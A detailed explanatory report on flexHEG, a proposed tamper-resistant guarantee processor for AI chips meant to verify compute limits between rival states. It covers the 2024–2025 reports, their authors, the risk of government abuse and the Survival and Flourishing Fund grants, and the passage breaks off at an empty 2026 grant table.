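# The FlexHEG project: its origins, contributors and funding

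## What flexHEG proposes and how it began in 2024

A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security system for AI accelerators, the chips (mostly data-centre GPUs) that train and run AI models. It would let a chip's owner prove to an outsider what the chip had and had not done, and could also block uses that break an agreed set of rules. Its founding documents, a short memo and a longer interim report, date from August 2024. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned a fuller three-part report, which appeared in 2025. Private donors separately paid for prototypes and engineering research.

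The proposal responds to a problem between rival states. A government may want limits on AI development but decline to bind its own companies because it cannot tell whether its competitors would keep to the same limits. Inspectors could check, but if they see enough of a training run to judge it, they may also see enough to copy parts of it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn that such openness could compromise national security and speed up the AI race by transferring technology between competitors. A neutral third party could inspect everything and report only whether the limits were kept, but finding one that every major power would trust is extremely hard. The researchers therefore propose using a device instead.

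*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes another approach that might be ready within a few years of serious effort. Data centres would contain narrow-purpose verification hardware, and one mutually verified data centre would run the privacy-preserving checks. FlexHEG moves the checking to the chip itself.

### How the design works

Each accelerator and all its memory would sit in a sealed casing, the secure enclosure, next to a second chip called the guarantee processor (the "secure processor" in the 2024 documents). The interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), places this chip between the accelerator and the rest of the world, so that data and instructions must pass through it when entering or leaving. Ideally, the chip would also read the accelerator's memory and usage meters,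 but it is less clear how far anyone could trust those readings, since the accelerator's design is usually secret.

The guarantee processor inspects this traffic and encrypts what leaves, so that only the intended recipient can read it. Petrie and colleagues estimated how much computation this encryption would take for Nvidia's H100 GPU. The H100's links to other chips carry 900 gigabytes a second, and encrypting one byte takes roughly 60 operations, so encryption would take 5.4 × 10¹³ operations a second, or about 3% of the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ that the H100 can perform.

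The guarantee processor also holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign statements about the chip's work. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a statement came from that device and has not been altered since. In the simplest arrangement, the system only signs statements, and the owner decides which ones to make and who receives them. In a stricter arrangement, the guarantee processor has a ruleset and an interlock, and the accelerator cannot execute any instruction the processor has not cleared.

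The casing must protect the signing key, because anyone who steals the key can forge signatures. One way to detect tampering is to run a fine mesh of conductors around the enclosure and continuously measure the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if a drill or probe breaks the mesh. A battery keeps the sensors running if mains power fails, and loss of the battery also counts as an attack. When the device detects an attack, it erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. The 2024 design would then permanently disable the accelerator, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses in its circuits. The 2025 report made disabling the accelerator optional.

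IBM and a company called Private Machines already sell devices with enclosures of this kind. The devices have the highest rating in FIPS 140-3, the American standard for such hardware, but they protect small cryptographic processors, which run much cooler than GPUs. Petrie and colleagues considered a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres, cooled from outside through two centimetres of copper. The copper alone would add about 42°C, putting the chip at 62°C when the outside is at 20°C, which looks manageable. They could not tell from the public literature whether a state's laboratories could defeat the best existing enclosures, or at what cost per chip. For a scheme meant for rival states, this gap is more serious than the heat. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), a call for research proposals,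 sets a lower standard than perfect security. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so an attack that needs expensive physical work on every chip, and often ruins it, might not be worthwhile.

Rules become outdated, so the guarantee processor's firmware (its built-in software) has to accept updates after the chip has left the factory. It also has to reject updates from anyone who just wants to remove the rules. The interim report proposes that the processor install an update only if a quorum of *k* out of *n* named parties has signed it. With five states and *k* set at four, no state could impose a rule alone, any two could block one, and updates would still be possible if one state lost its key. An update can also change the list of parties or the number of signatures required.

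An owner who disliked a new rule could leave the update uninstalled. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a licence that expires, perhaps every three months, and specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. The chip stops working without a current licence. Licences can arrive by any channel, so even a chip with no internet connection could receive one. Because owners would have to accept updates, the quorum might gradually tighten the rules until owners could do very little with their hardware. The proposed safeguard is a permanently approved baseline ruleset that every chip may return to. This ruleset might, for example, only cap the size of the cluster a chip can join.

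### Counting computation with receipts

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, are the usual count of how much computation went into a model, and a ceiling on FLOP is among the simplest rules that two states might want to check. Take three chips, A, B and C, and an agreement that every model must use less than 100 units of computation. (The numbers are invented; a unit could stand for 10²¹ FLOP.)

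During training, chips A, B and C use 40, 35 and 20 units of compute on their shares of the work. Each chip's guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt for that amount to the partial result it passes on. Another guarantee processor checks the three signatures, adds the figures and signs a new receipt showing that result K took 95 units. It then signs a less precise one, showing only that K took less than 100. The owner gives just this last receipt to the other state, which learns that the model is within the limit but not whether the total was 95 or 12, or how the chips divided the work. In the general form that Petrie and colleagues gave in 2025, a guarantee processor combines receipts for X, Y and Z FLOP into one for X + Y + Z FLOP, then signs another showing only that K took less than L FLOP.

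Suppose the owner now wants to train K for another 10 units. That would bring the total to 105, and no guarantee processor would sign the claim "less than 100" for the new version. If the parties had chosen enforcement as well as verification, the processor would block the extra work before it ran.

Counting the total work is harder when the work branches. Suppose K, at 95 units, goes to both A and B, each chip adds one unit, and C merges the two results. Adding the receipts gives 96 + 96 = 192, but the chips have done only 97 units of work. The receipts must therefore record where each unit came from, and in August 2024 Petrie and colleagues still listed how to do this efficiently among their open research questions. An owner might also cheat by passing off the output of another computation as training data, which would then enter without a receipt for the work that produced it. Petrie and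 colleagues thought this was probably solvable, for example by requiring developers to keep verifiable records of their data for later inspection.

Receipts can also support claims about what did not happen. If the three chips could have performed 200 units in a month, and their receipts show 95 for model K, 60 for simulations and 45 idle, then no capacity was left for a secret training run. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. It covers only the chips in the scheme, and a stockpile of ordinary accelerators elsewhere would leave no receipts.

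### The reports of January 2024

Several researchers had already proposed governing AI through its chips. On 8 January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, announced *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, written in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (CNAS, 2024). The report proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, the licence was valid. Knight's Wired article, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (2024), explained that a government or an international regulator could issue such licences and cut off access to AI training by refusing to renew them.

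Aarne, Fist and Withers pointed out that much of the machinery was already in commercial use. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. These products lack protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add it. The first intended use in the report was American export control, with international agreements as a later one.

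Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, wrote the second report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. It also started from export controls, and looked for technical features that could exempt a chip from them. FlexHEG adopted one of its mechanisms, the "Fixed Set", more or less directly as the model for the baseline ruleset. In the version that Petrie and colleagues sketch, chips exchange data only slowly by default. To form a small cluster, an owner requests a particular group of chips, which confirm the membership with one another and check that their combined speed is below a threshold. Chips in the group then communicate with one another at full speed, but traffic to the outside stays slow, which makes it impractical to link many small clusters into one large one.

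### The memo, the interim report and their origin

The shorter of the two founding documents, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, is a memo of a few pages, marked version 1.2 and dated August 2024. It lists no author. It was written for funders, who were free to reuse its wording in their own calls, and for engineering teams, who could send in a short expression of interest. The memo divides the technology into four layers: the secure processor, the inputs it needs to judge compliance, tamper detection with a means of disabling the chip, and a power source that works offline. The power layer includes a fail-safe. If the chip carries nanothermite, a material that would burn it out, the circuit that keeps the nanothermite from igniting should need electricity, so that cutting the power sets it off.

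According to the memo, two features together set flexHEG apart from other proposals. Nobody should be able to bypass the checks without wrecking the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware. Neither feature was wholly new. CNAS had already raised the possibility of sending new export rules to chips as a software update, and had named full tamper-proofing as the last stage of its plan. The flexHEG proposal included both from the start, along with a processor general enough to check compliance with rules nobody had yet written.

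FlexHEG differs more clearly from the CNAS plan in who is in charge. Under the CNAS plan, a manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences, and the plan as a whole relied on tracking who owned which chip and, where necessary, on inspections. FlexHEG would give a quorum of parties who need not trust one another the power to change the rules, and would publish the design so that each of them could audit it. The memo also suggested that this might make chip registries and human inspections unnecessary, but the 2025 report retreated from that claim.

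James Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple signed the interim report, dated 23 August 2024. Aarne's involvement links it directly to the CNAS work. The report turns the memo's outline into 18 technical objectives and assesses a possible design against each. Ten are properties that a complete system must have, and eight are practical constraints such as cooling, cost and ease of repair. The four also considered cheaper variants, including new firmware for existing chips and a bolt-on device to monitor power use. They preferred a separate guarantee processor because outsiders could audit it more easily than a block inside a closed-source accelerator. They acknowledged that someone might intercept accelerators in the supply chain before the processor was attached, unless each accelerator was built to work only with its own guarantee processor. They concluded that some version of flexHEG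 could be built, but that the achievable level of security and the effect on price and performance were still unknown.

Dalrymple, who goes by the name davidad, came up with the original concept. Petrie and colleagues credit him with it in a footnote to the 2025 report, which he co-wrote. It is unclear when he first proposed it. Dalrymple's *flexHEG* (2025), a talk he gave on 8 February 2025, nearly six months after the interim report, sets out the concept in his own words. He defined flexHEG as a set of requirements, which any number of devices might meet, for splitting control of a chip between its owner and a governing authority. The owner must be able to trust that the chip will never be used for covert surveillance, whatever firmware is installed later, and the authority must be able to trust that forbidden computations will not run, whatever the owner tries. The authority may block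 computations only under policies that it has disclosed. Dalrymple wanted those policies to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, fast enough to respond to an AI emergency, whereas the interim report had described a timescale of months. He also wanted the quorum to be able to change itself, so that a scheme started by one country could pass to many without new chips.

Both founding documents are on the website of Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. The interim report does not list him among its authors or the people they thank, but he argued for the idea in an October 2024 essay, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. He wrote that no reliable way yet existed to verify compliance with an AI treaty and that flexible hardware mechanisms might provide one. He cited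 the interim report alongside the RAND and CNAS reports, and thanked Dalrymple for feedback.

The project's name has varied somewhat. The memo and the reports expand the final letter of flexHEG as "guarantee", which fits the memo's opening claim that AI governance cannot succeed without guarantees of compliance. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants for 2024 describes a payment to the company Saturn Data as support for prototyping flexible hardware-enabled "governors", and Davidad spoke at one point in his talk of a "governance mechanism", which is close to the wording of RAND's title. The grant entry gives only the year, so it doesn't show whether "governors" was an earlier name or just a loose expansion of the acronym.

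## The authors, their reports and how the idea changed

### The four authors

The interim report lists Onni Aarne at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and Nora Ammann and davidad at ARIA. It gives no affiliation for James Petrie, its first author.

Petrie once worked as a firmware engineer at Intel. His doctorate in applied mathematics was on decentralised contact tracing, which lets phones warn people that they may have caught Covid-19 without a central database of who met whom. According to *James Petrie*, a profile by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the approach later reached nearly 100 million people. He went on to study pandemic defence as a postdoc at Oxford, held a visiting fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and did technical work for IAPS and ARIA. The profile gives no dates for these posts. The Singapore Conference on AI's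 April 2025 page, *James Petrie*, lists him as both an Oxford postdoc and a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Oxford is therefore his most likely affiliation in August 2024, but neither page confirms this. He now leads the Future of Life Institute's work on compute security and governance, where his projects include off-switches built into AI chips. He also worked with Gabriel Kulp, first author of RAND's January 2024 report, on *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

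Aarne has worked on compute policy since 2022. Three months after the CNAS report, he and Asher Brass published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and flexHEG took up the idea, so that a chip could refuse to run unless it confirmed it was near a trusted landmark server. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as IAPS's research lead for compute policy. He is also setting up a group on institutional resilience at IAPS, and has recently worked on ways to prevent extreme concentrations of power.

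Ammann's background is in research management. She worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and co-founded PIBBSS, which brings ideas from other sciences into AI safety. In 2024 she announced in *New Executive Team and Board PIBBSS* that she was stepping down as its director to join ARIA as a technical specialist under davidad. She wrote about flexHEG again in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, which the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published in August 2025. Writing in a personal capacity, she argued that verification hardware could make it feasible to export AI chips widely while keeping control over their use.

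Davidad is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter before he joined ARIA. He launched its Safeguarded AI programme, which develops mathematical methods for proving that software and other systems behave as intended. He ran the programme for almost three years before handing it over to Ammann (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026), and is now its technical advisor.

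### ARIA's commission and the three reports

The opening page of each part of the 2025 report credits ARIA with commissioning the work but does not give the programme or the amount. The funding probably came from a six-month research contract with IAPS, worth £85,560 including VAT, which ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) lists under Safeguarded AI. ARIA awarded the contract without a competition on 24 October 2024. The entry does not mention flexHEG, but IAPS was Aarne's employer, and six months from the award date ends in April 2025, the month printed on all three parts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million, of which the contract is about 0.15%.

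Davidad and Ammann were both ARIA employees when they helped write Part I, the overview of work that ARIA had paid for. Davidad had conceived the idea behind the work and was running the programme, with Ammann on his staff, but an appendix to Part I sets aside much of davidad's original version.

Petrie submitted Part III, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), to the preprint server arXiv on 18 June 2025. Its page headers link to PDFs of Parts I and II on flexheg.com, the reports' website.

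Part I, an overview by all four authors, includes a hypothetical path from existing products to an international system. Cloud companies already want to stop thieves from copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. American export controls give them another reason to prove where their chips are and what those chips are doing. These pressures might lead to chips that can sign statements about their work, protected at first by little more than locks, seals and cameras. Governments could then require such chips in some foreign data centres. If a serious AI incident later persuaded rival states to coordinate, they could use these chips as a stopgap while they built something they trusted more.

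Part II, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), sets 25 requirements for a full system, including readiness for large-scale deployment by 2027. Petrie and Aarne chose that date because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might still be developing AI in them years later. The deadline is a reason not to build the guarantee processor into new accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimated that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts.

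They therefore looked for parts that someone other than the chip's manufacturer could replace. The most promising was the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Since the accelerator's traffic already passes through it, a modified version could serve as the guarantee processor. New firmware or software would be quicker still, but would rely on the chip's existing security. On some chips, for instance, an attacker can get forged firmware accepted by disturbing the voltage as the chip checks the signature.

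Even the faster routes have probably missed the date. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab, a related effort that lists Petrie among its people, expected to release its first design profile in late 2026 and proof-of-concept systems only after that, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*.

Part III covers international security, starting with how rival states could come to trust the same device. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point to long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. Publishing a design doesn't rule out such a flaw. Experts from each side could review every design choice together, or they could design the device jointly from scratch. If the two sides couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, built to a common specification. All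 traffic would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The two sides could also nest their enclosures. A country on neither side could then trust the device as long as it believed that the two would not collude.

Even if the design is trusted, Aarne and Petrie want an international body to oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. They also want intelligence agencies to watch for secret stockpiles.

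### Davidad's original vision and the broader definition

The original vision, recorded in Appendix A of Part I, was more hands-off, with chips enforcing an agreed ruleset entirely by themselves. Because the chips would be tamper-proof and their software free of bugs, they would not need to send information to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The ruleset would also restrict later updates to itself, so that none could, for example, make chips report on their owners.

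Petrie and colleagues, including davidad, concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible, at least for the first generations of devices. One reason is that a chip cannot detect intent. The same search for weaknesses in a computer system can help someone repair them or break in. Many of the properties that make a model safe are also too loosely defined for a program to check, especially when the developer may be trying to fool it. If the chip cannot settle such questions, someone outside it has to, and they will need at least some information about what the chip is doing.

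The vision also depends on the checks, the update process and the enclosure all being essentially flawless. Petrie and colleagues thought that nobody could justify so much trust in a technology before it had been widely used. Early devices would therefore need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations, information that no authority was supposed to need.

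Limits on future rules would be hard to implement. Engineers would need a formal language for writing rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home". The language would have to be general enough to express rules that nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what a given rule could do. A layer of firmware beneath it would enforce the limits, and nobody could ever update that layer, so any mistake in it would be permanent. Even if all this worked, the states that set the rules might not agree to limit which rules they could set later.

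States might also see a binding ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty, and it might be less stable than an agreement that relied on verification, even though it is harder to leave. Aarne and Petrie argue that the difficulty of leaving can trap the honest side. If verification shows that one state is cheating, the other can abandon the limits immediately. Under a ruleset, the cheating state may have spent years secretly learning to defeat the restrictions while its rival's chips go on enforcing them. If any rule change needs the cheating state's signature, it can also refuse to release the others.

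This head start matters in their model of a race between two blocs. An agreement can hold if defecting first gives at most a 75% chance of winning, if winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and if both sides put the risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race at 10% or more. For illustration, the present balance can be scored at 1, victory at 1.5, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −1, though the last two scores are invented. Without any risk of catastrophe, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, more than the 1 for staying in the agreement. A 10% risk lowers the value of defecting to 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 = 0.91, so staying is better. But if a longer head start raises the chance of winning to 90%, defecting is worth about 1.12 even with that risk, and the agreement no longer holds.

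Aarne and Petrie accept that a ruleset would be more stable in one case. If a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours, its rivals would have no time to respond, and only a chip that blocked the violation would help. In 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible.

The 2025 definition of flexHEG is broader. Devices must still be transparent and updatable, and their basic functions must not depend on contacting an authority. But owners may now send verified information to others, either by choice or because a government compels them, and an enforced ruleset is only one of several ways to configure the device. Petrie and colleagues thought the best way to keep the spirit of the original was to use flexHEGs only for verification, without forced updates, and perhaps with voluntary commitments that owners cannot undo for a set period.

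This choice also makes the engineering easier. Petrie and Aarne say that verification works as long as nobody can tamper with a large number of devices undetected. A promise about future use requires stronger protection, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break the device open. The enclosure then has to disable the accelerator before they get through.

Davidad's own specification, from his February 2025 talk, is closer to the original vision. He treated the power to block computations as the core function for governance, so a device that can only verify would count as a flexHEG under Part I but not under his definition. He also still wanted updates to be able to rule out some future policies irreversibly. He allowed location checks, which the original vision did not need, provided they did not open a channel for covert surveillance. Satellites could broadcast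 signed signals, and the chip could use them to determine its location, receiving them through a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out.

He was more confident about flawless software than Petrie and colleagues were in the appendix. He cited HACMS, a project that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write programs with no exploitable bugs, and he expected AI to make the necessary proofs much cheaper. He was less sure about physical attacks, but argued that anything leaving a sealed device has to cross its surface, where sensors can detect intruders and artificial noise can hide leaking signals. His argument about software answers only part of the objection in the appendix. A proof shows that a program satisfies its specification, but Petrie and colleagues also doubted that anyone could write a good enough specification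 of a "backdoor".

He intended the chips to keep a model's weights encrypted during training and release them only once the model had passed its safety tests. The chips could also require a tradable token, like a taxi medallion, to run an advanced AI agent, with perhaps 50,000 tokens worldwide.

### The risk of government abuse

A system that can restrict AI chips worldwide would give great power to whoever controls it. A government might use it to hold back a foreign competitor or to control its own citizens. Petrie and colleagues raised this problem in their 2024 interim report and acknowledged that the mechanisms could in principle make mass surveillance more efficient.

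They first replied that flexHEGs belong on data-centre chips, not personal devices, and that governments can already do much of this. A government could allow only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips, and order those companies to monitor their customers. In 2025 they added that states would adopt something like flexHEG only if they came to think AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that they would then impose some form of oversight anyway. These arguments are more reassuring about a government already determined to exert control than about one that would do so only because a ready-made system made it easier.

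The main safeguard against abuse by one state is the requirement for several signatures. Part III examines who should provide them. If a large majority of states can change the rules, they could use that power against another state, for instance by slowing down the type of chip it mostly uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. Vetoes make both abusive and useful rules harder to pass, and the state least worried about a danger would decide how much of it every state had to accept.

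Expiring updates give veto-holders another kind of power, because every chip eventually locks if they cannot agree on the next update. One state could therefore withhold its approval to force concessions from the rest. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current rules, but with only three approvers, two could still refuse an extension to force concessions from the third. If a single signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. One possible remedy is to keep each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that no state could secretly approve two conflicting updates.

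Operating licences carry a similar danger, because whoever issues them can switch off a particular user's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough to keep a chip running, so that disabling it would require all of them to agree.

The permanent baseline ruleset limits how far small users can be restricted. In Part III's version, any sufficiently small cluster could run whatever its owner liked. Aarne and Petrie would set the limit at roughly the amount of computing power that malicious actors could obtain anyway. Certain approved workloads, such as running a model already judged safe, could also be permanently permitted. A company training frontier models would get little protection, because its work needs far larger clusters.

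If the chip only verifies and does not enforce, no government can use the chip itself to block anything, which removes the most dangerous power. The owner can also see what each statement will reveal and refuse to provide the statement, for example if the demand is illegal. A government can still punish the refusal, so the owner's protection depends on the country's laws and courts.

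## Who paid, how much and how the grants were chosen

ARIA's contract paid for reports. Most of the money for hardware came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and later became one of the largest private donors to AI safety. Tallinn wrote in *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* that his donations had funded $51 million of grants that year. The 2024 grant lists assign about $3.6 million of his money to flexHEG, equal to about 7% of the $51 million, though some of the $3.6 million may have gone out in 2025.

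Tallinn chooses many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects applications, has outside assessors judge them, and publishes recommendations to donors. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. A separate firm, Survival and Flourishing Corp, pays the grants to companies, and Tallinn is its main client.

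The sums below are therefore recommendations, not confirmed payments. SFF warned that some of the flexHEG grants might fall through if the donors found them too difficult or slow to finalise. In its general guidance of March 2026, SFF also explains that it does not track what grantees do after it makes a recommendation.

### The 2024 flexHEG round

SFF's call for flexHEG proposals drew on the memo and the interim report, so it cannot have opened much before the end of August 2024. SFF held a question session for applicants on 20 September and extended the deadline to 6 October. It expected to award between $1 million and $4 million in grants by the end of December. This schedule was quick for SFF, whose rounds generally take six to eight months from first announcement to recommendations.

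Individuals, charities and companies could apply, but companies had to be in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. SFF also waived its usual requirement that applicants have a Speculation Grant, a fast-track award made outside the main process, to be guaranteed consideration. This probably helped hardware engineers with no previous contact with SFF.

Three donors, whom SFF calls Funders, provided the money: Tallinn; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), where James Petrie now works; and Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the drug-discovery company Recursion. FLI's *2024 Grants* page confirms that FLI took part but gives no amounts.

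Four people evaluated the applications as Recommenders. Two of them, Matthew Gray (known online as Vaniver) and Richard Mallah, agreed to let SFF publish their names. The round's recommended grants totaled $4.1 million, just above the top of the expected range. SFF's 2024 main round exceeded its upper estimate by more, reaching $19.86 million against an estimate of $15 million.

### How the S-Process works

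SFF set the amounts using the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Each Recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and the process then simulates how the Recommenders would spend a budget based on those estimates.

In this invented example, two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $500,000 to divide among three applicants. One wants to build a tamper-detecting mesh, another to write firmware, and the third to study cooling.

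Ana and Ben start by writing a marginal utility function for every applicant, a curve giving the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. It usually slopes downwards, because the first dollars pay for the most useful work, and it reaches zero when the applicant has no good use for more. In a 2021 round, Recommenders set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money was useless, and how much the curve bent in between.

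| Value of each further $100,000 | Mesh | Firmware | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 9, 8, 7 … | 1, 0 | 7, 6, 5 … |
| Ben | 1, 0 | 10, 9, 8, 7 … | 7, 6, 5 … |

Ana and Ben then discuss the applicants and can revise their curves. Meanwhile, the Funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders, estimating the value of letting each one direct another dollar. The software uses the Funder's curves to divide a simulated budget among the Recommenders, according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). In this example, Ana gets $300,000 and Ben gets $200,000.

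The software now allocates their money in turns, each time putting it where that Recommender values it most at that point. Ana's first $100,000 goes to the mesh (10 points) and Ben's to the firmware (10). Their next turns go the same way (9 points each), and Ana's last $100,000 also goes to the mesh (8). The mesh project ends up with $300,000, the firmware with $200,000 and the cooling study with nothing. In 2021 the software used steps of $1,000, which gives a smoother result by the same method. Finally, the Funder can adjust the amounts.

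The cooling study loses even though its first $100,000 has the highest average score, at 7 compared with 5.5 for each of the others. SFF intends its process to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone quite likes. The cooling study could still get some money from a larger budget, because Ana's interest in the mesh falls as its funding grows. With $500,000 of her own, she would have given the mesh $400,000 and the cooling study $100,000.

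In its main 2024 round, SFF also added a simulated Recommender that used the average of everyone's curves and directed $1.69 million. In the example, it would have started with the cooling study. SFF did not mention a simulated Recommender in its announcement of the flexHEG results.

SFF also did not publish the curves, the number of applicants or the amount that each Recommender directed, so readers cannot tell whether a given flexHEG grant had the support of all four Recommenders or just one. Recommenders who strongly object to a grant can ask SFF to mark it with an asterisk, but none did so in this round.

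### Who gave what to whom

SFF recommended nine grants to eight recipients, counting the two universities that shared a grant as one. Earendil received separate grants for two projects.

| Recipient | Type | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | Company | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil (Security Layers Project) | Company | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
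| Earendil (Standards Infrastructure Project) | Company | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | University | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | Company | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | Universities | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
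| Mila | Non-profit | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** |

Companies were to receive $3,032,000, or 74% of the total. Earendil's two grants total $1,342,000, making it the largest recipient, ahead of Amodo. Worcester would get two-thirds of the shared university grant, about $155,000, and Amherst the rest.

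All of Tallinn's money in this round went to companies, and all of FLI's went to universities and non-profits. Borgeson gave something to every project, but 83% of his money went to companies. SFF gave no reason for the split, and the Recommenders' scores alone would be unlikely to produce one so clean. A more likely explanation is that American law makes it easier for charities such as FLI to give to other charities and universities than to companies, while Tallinn can pay companies through Survival and Flourishing Corp. Tallinn has no general objection to funding universities, since in the main round that year he was due to give $326,000 to a laboratory at Brown and $365,000 to Berkeley.

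The grants were also large for SFF. According to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), Tallinn was the only Funder of the $19.86 million main round. Twelve Recommenders, working in three tracks, divided his money among about 80 recipients, averaging roughly $250,000 each. The flexHEG round was about a fifth of the size, but its nine grants averaged $455,000. The only main-round grant larger than Amodo's was $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety policy.

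### Grants without applications

Tallinn also funded flexHEG through SFF's Initiative Committee, which started in 2024 and looks for projects itself instead of taking applications. According to SFF, Tallinn discusses possible grants with two SFF advisers, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and with two to five anonymous members, who vote on each proposal.

The committee's list for 2024 has four entries for flexHEG, all paid for by Tallinn:

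| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Saturn Data | $500,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $200,000 |
| Jacob Lagerros | $100,000 |
| Jacob Lagerros | $100,000 |

Lagerros co-founded Lightcone, a non-profit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Lightcone's entry and both of his list the same purpose, "General support of flexHEG prototyping", and the same recipient, the Center for Applied Rationality, which also received Lightcone's general funding. The three entries may therefore be for a single $400,000 project.

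The two Lagerros entries are identical in every column, so one could be a mistake. Several other organisations appear more than once on the list, but their entries always differ. The Collective Intelligence Project, for example, has two grants of $500,000 with different purposes and receiving bodies. However, seven unrelated grants separate the Lagerros entries, and an accidental copy would more often be next to the original. Both entries were also still on SFF's full list of grants in November 2026. They seem somewhat more likely to be two instalments than a duplicate, but the list has no exact dates to settle it.

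If both entries are genuine, the committee's flexHEG grants come to $900,000, about 5% of the $16.6 million on its list for the year. The dedicated round brings the total to $5.0 million, of which Tallinn's share is $3.6 million, or 72%. If one entry is a duplicate, the total falls to $4.9 million and Tallinn's share to $3.5 million. Either way, the private donors' total was more than 40 times the £85,560 ARIA contract that probably paid for the 2025 reports.

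The committee also recommended $4 million for Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. The flexHEG total excludes this money because it was for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity, but includes Mila's $29,000 from the dedicated round.

### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

SFF has not held a second flexHEG round. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists only one through 2025, and the special rounds of 2026 were for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. After that one round, anyone seeking SFF funding to build verification hardware had to apply to the main rounds and compete with every other kind of project.

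SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $186,000 for Ulyssean, out of $34.33 million in total. Lagerros is the chief executive of Ulyssean, which builds software and hardware for AI data centres, according to its investor Entrepreneurs First. The whole recommendation came from Recommenders in the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating power, rather than from those in the larger Main Track.

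In 2026 the main round grew to $63.64 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a donor. The SFF grant list for that year has two entries close to flexHEG:

| Recipient | Purpose | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
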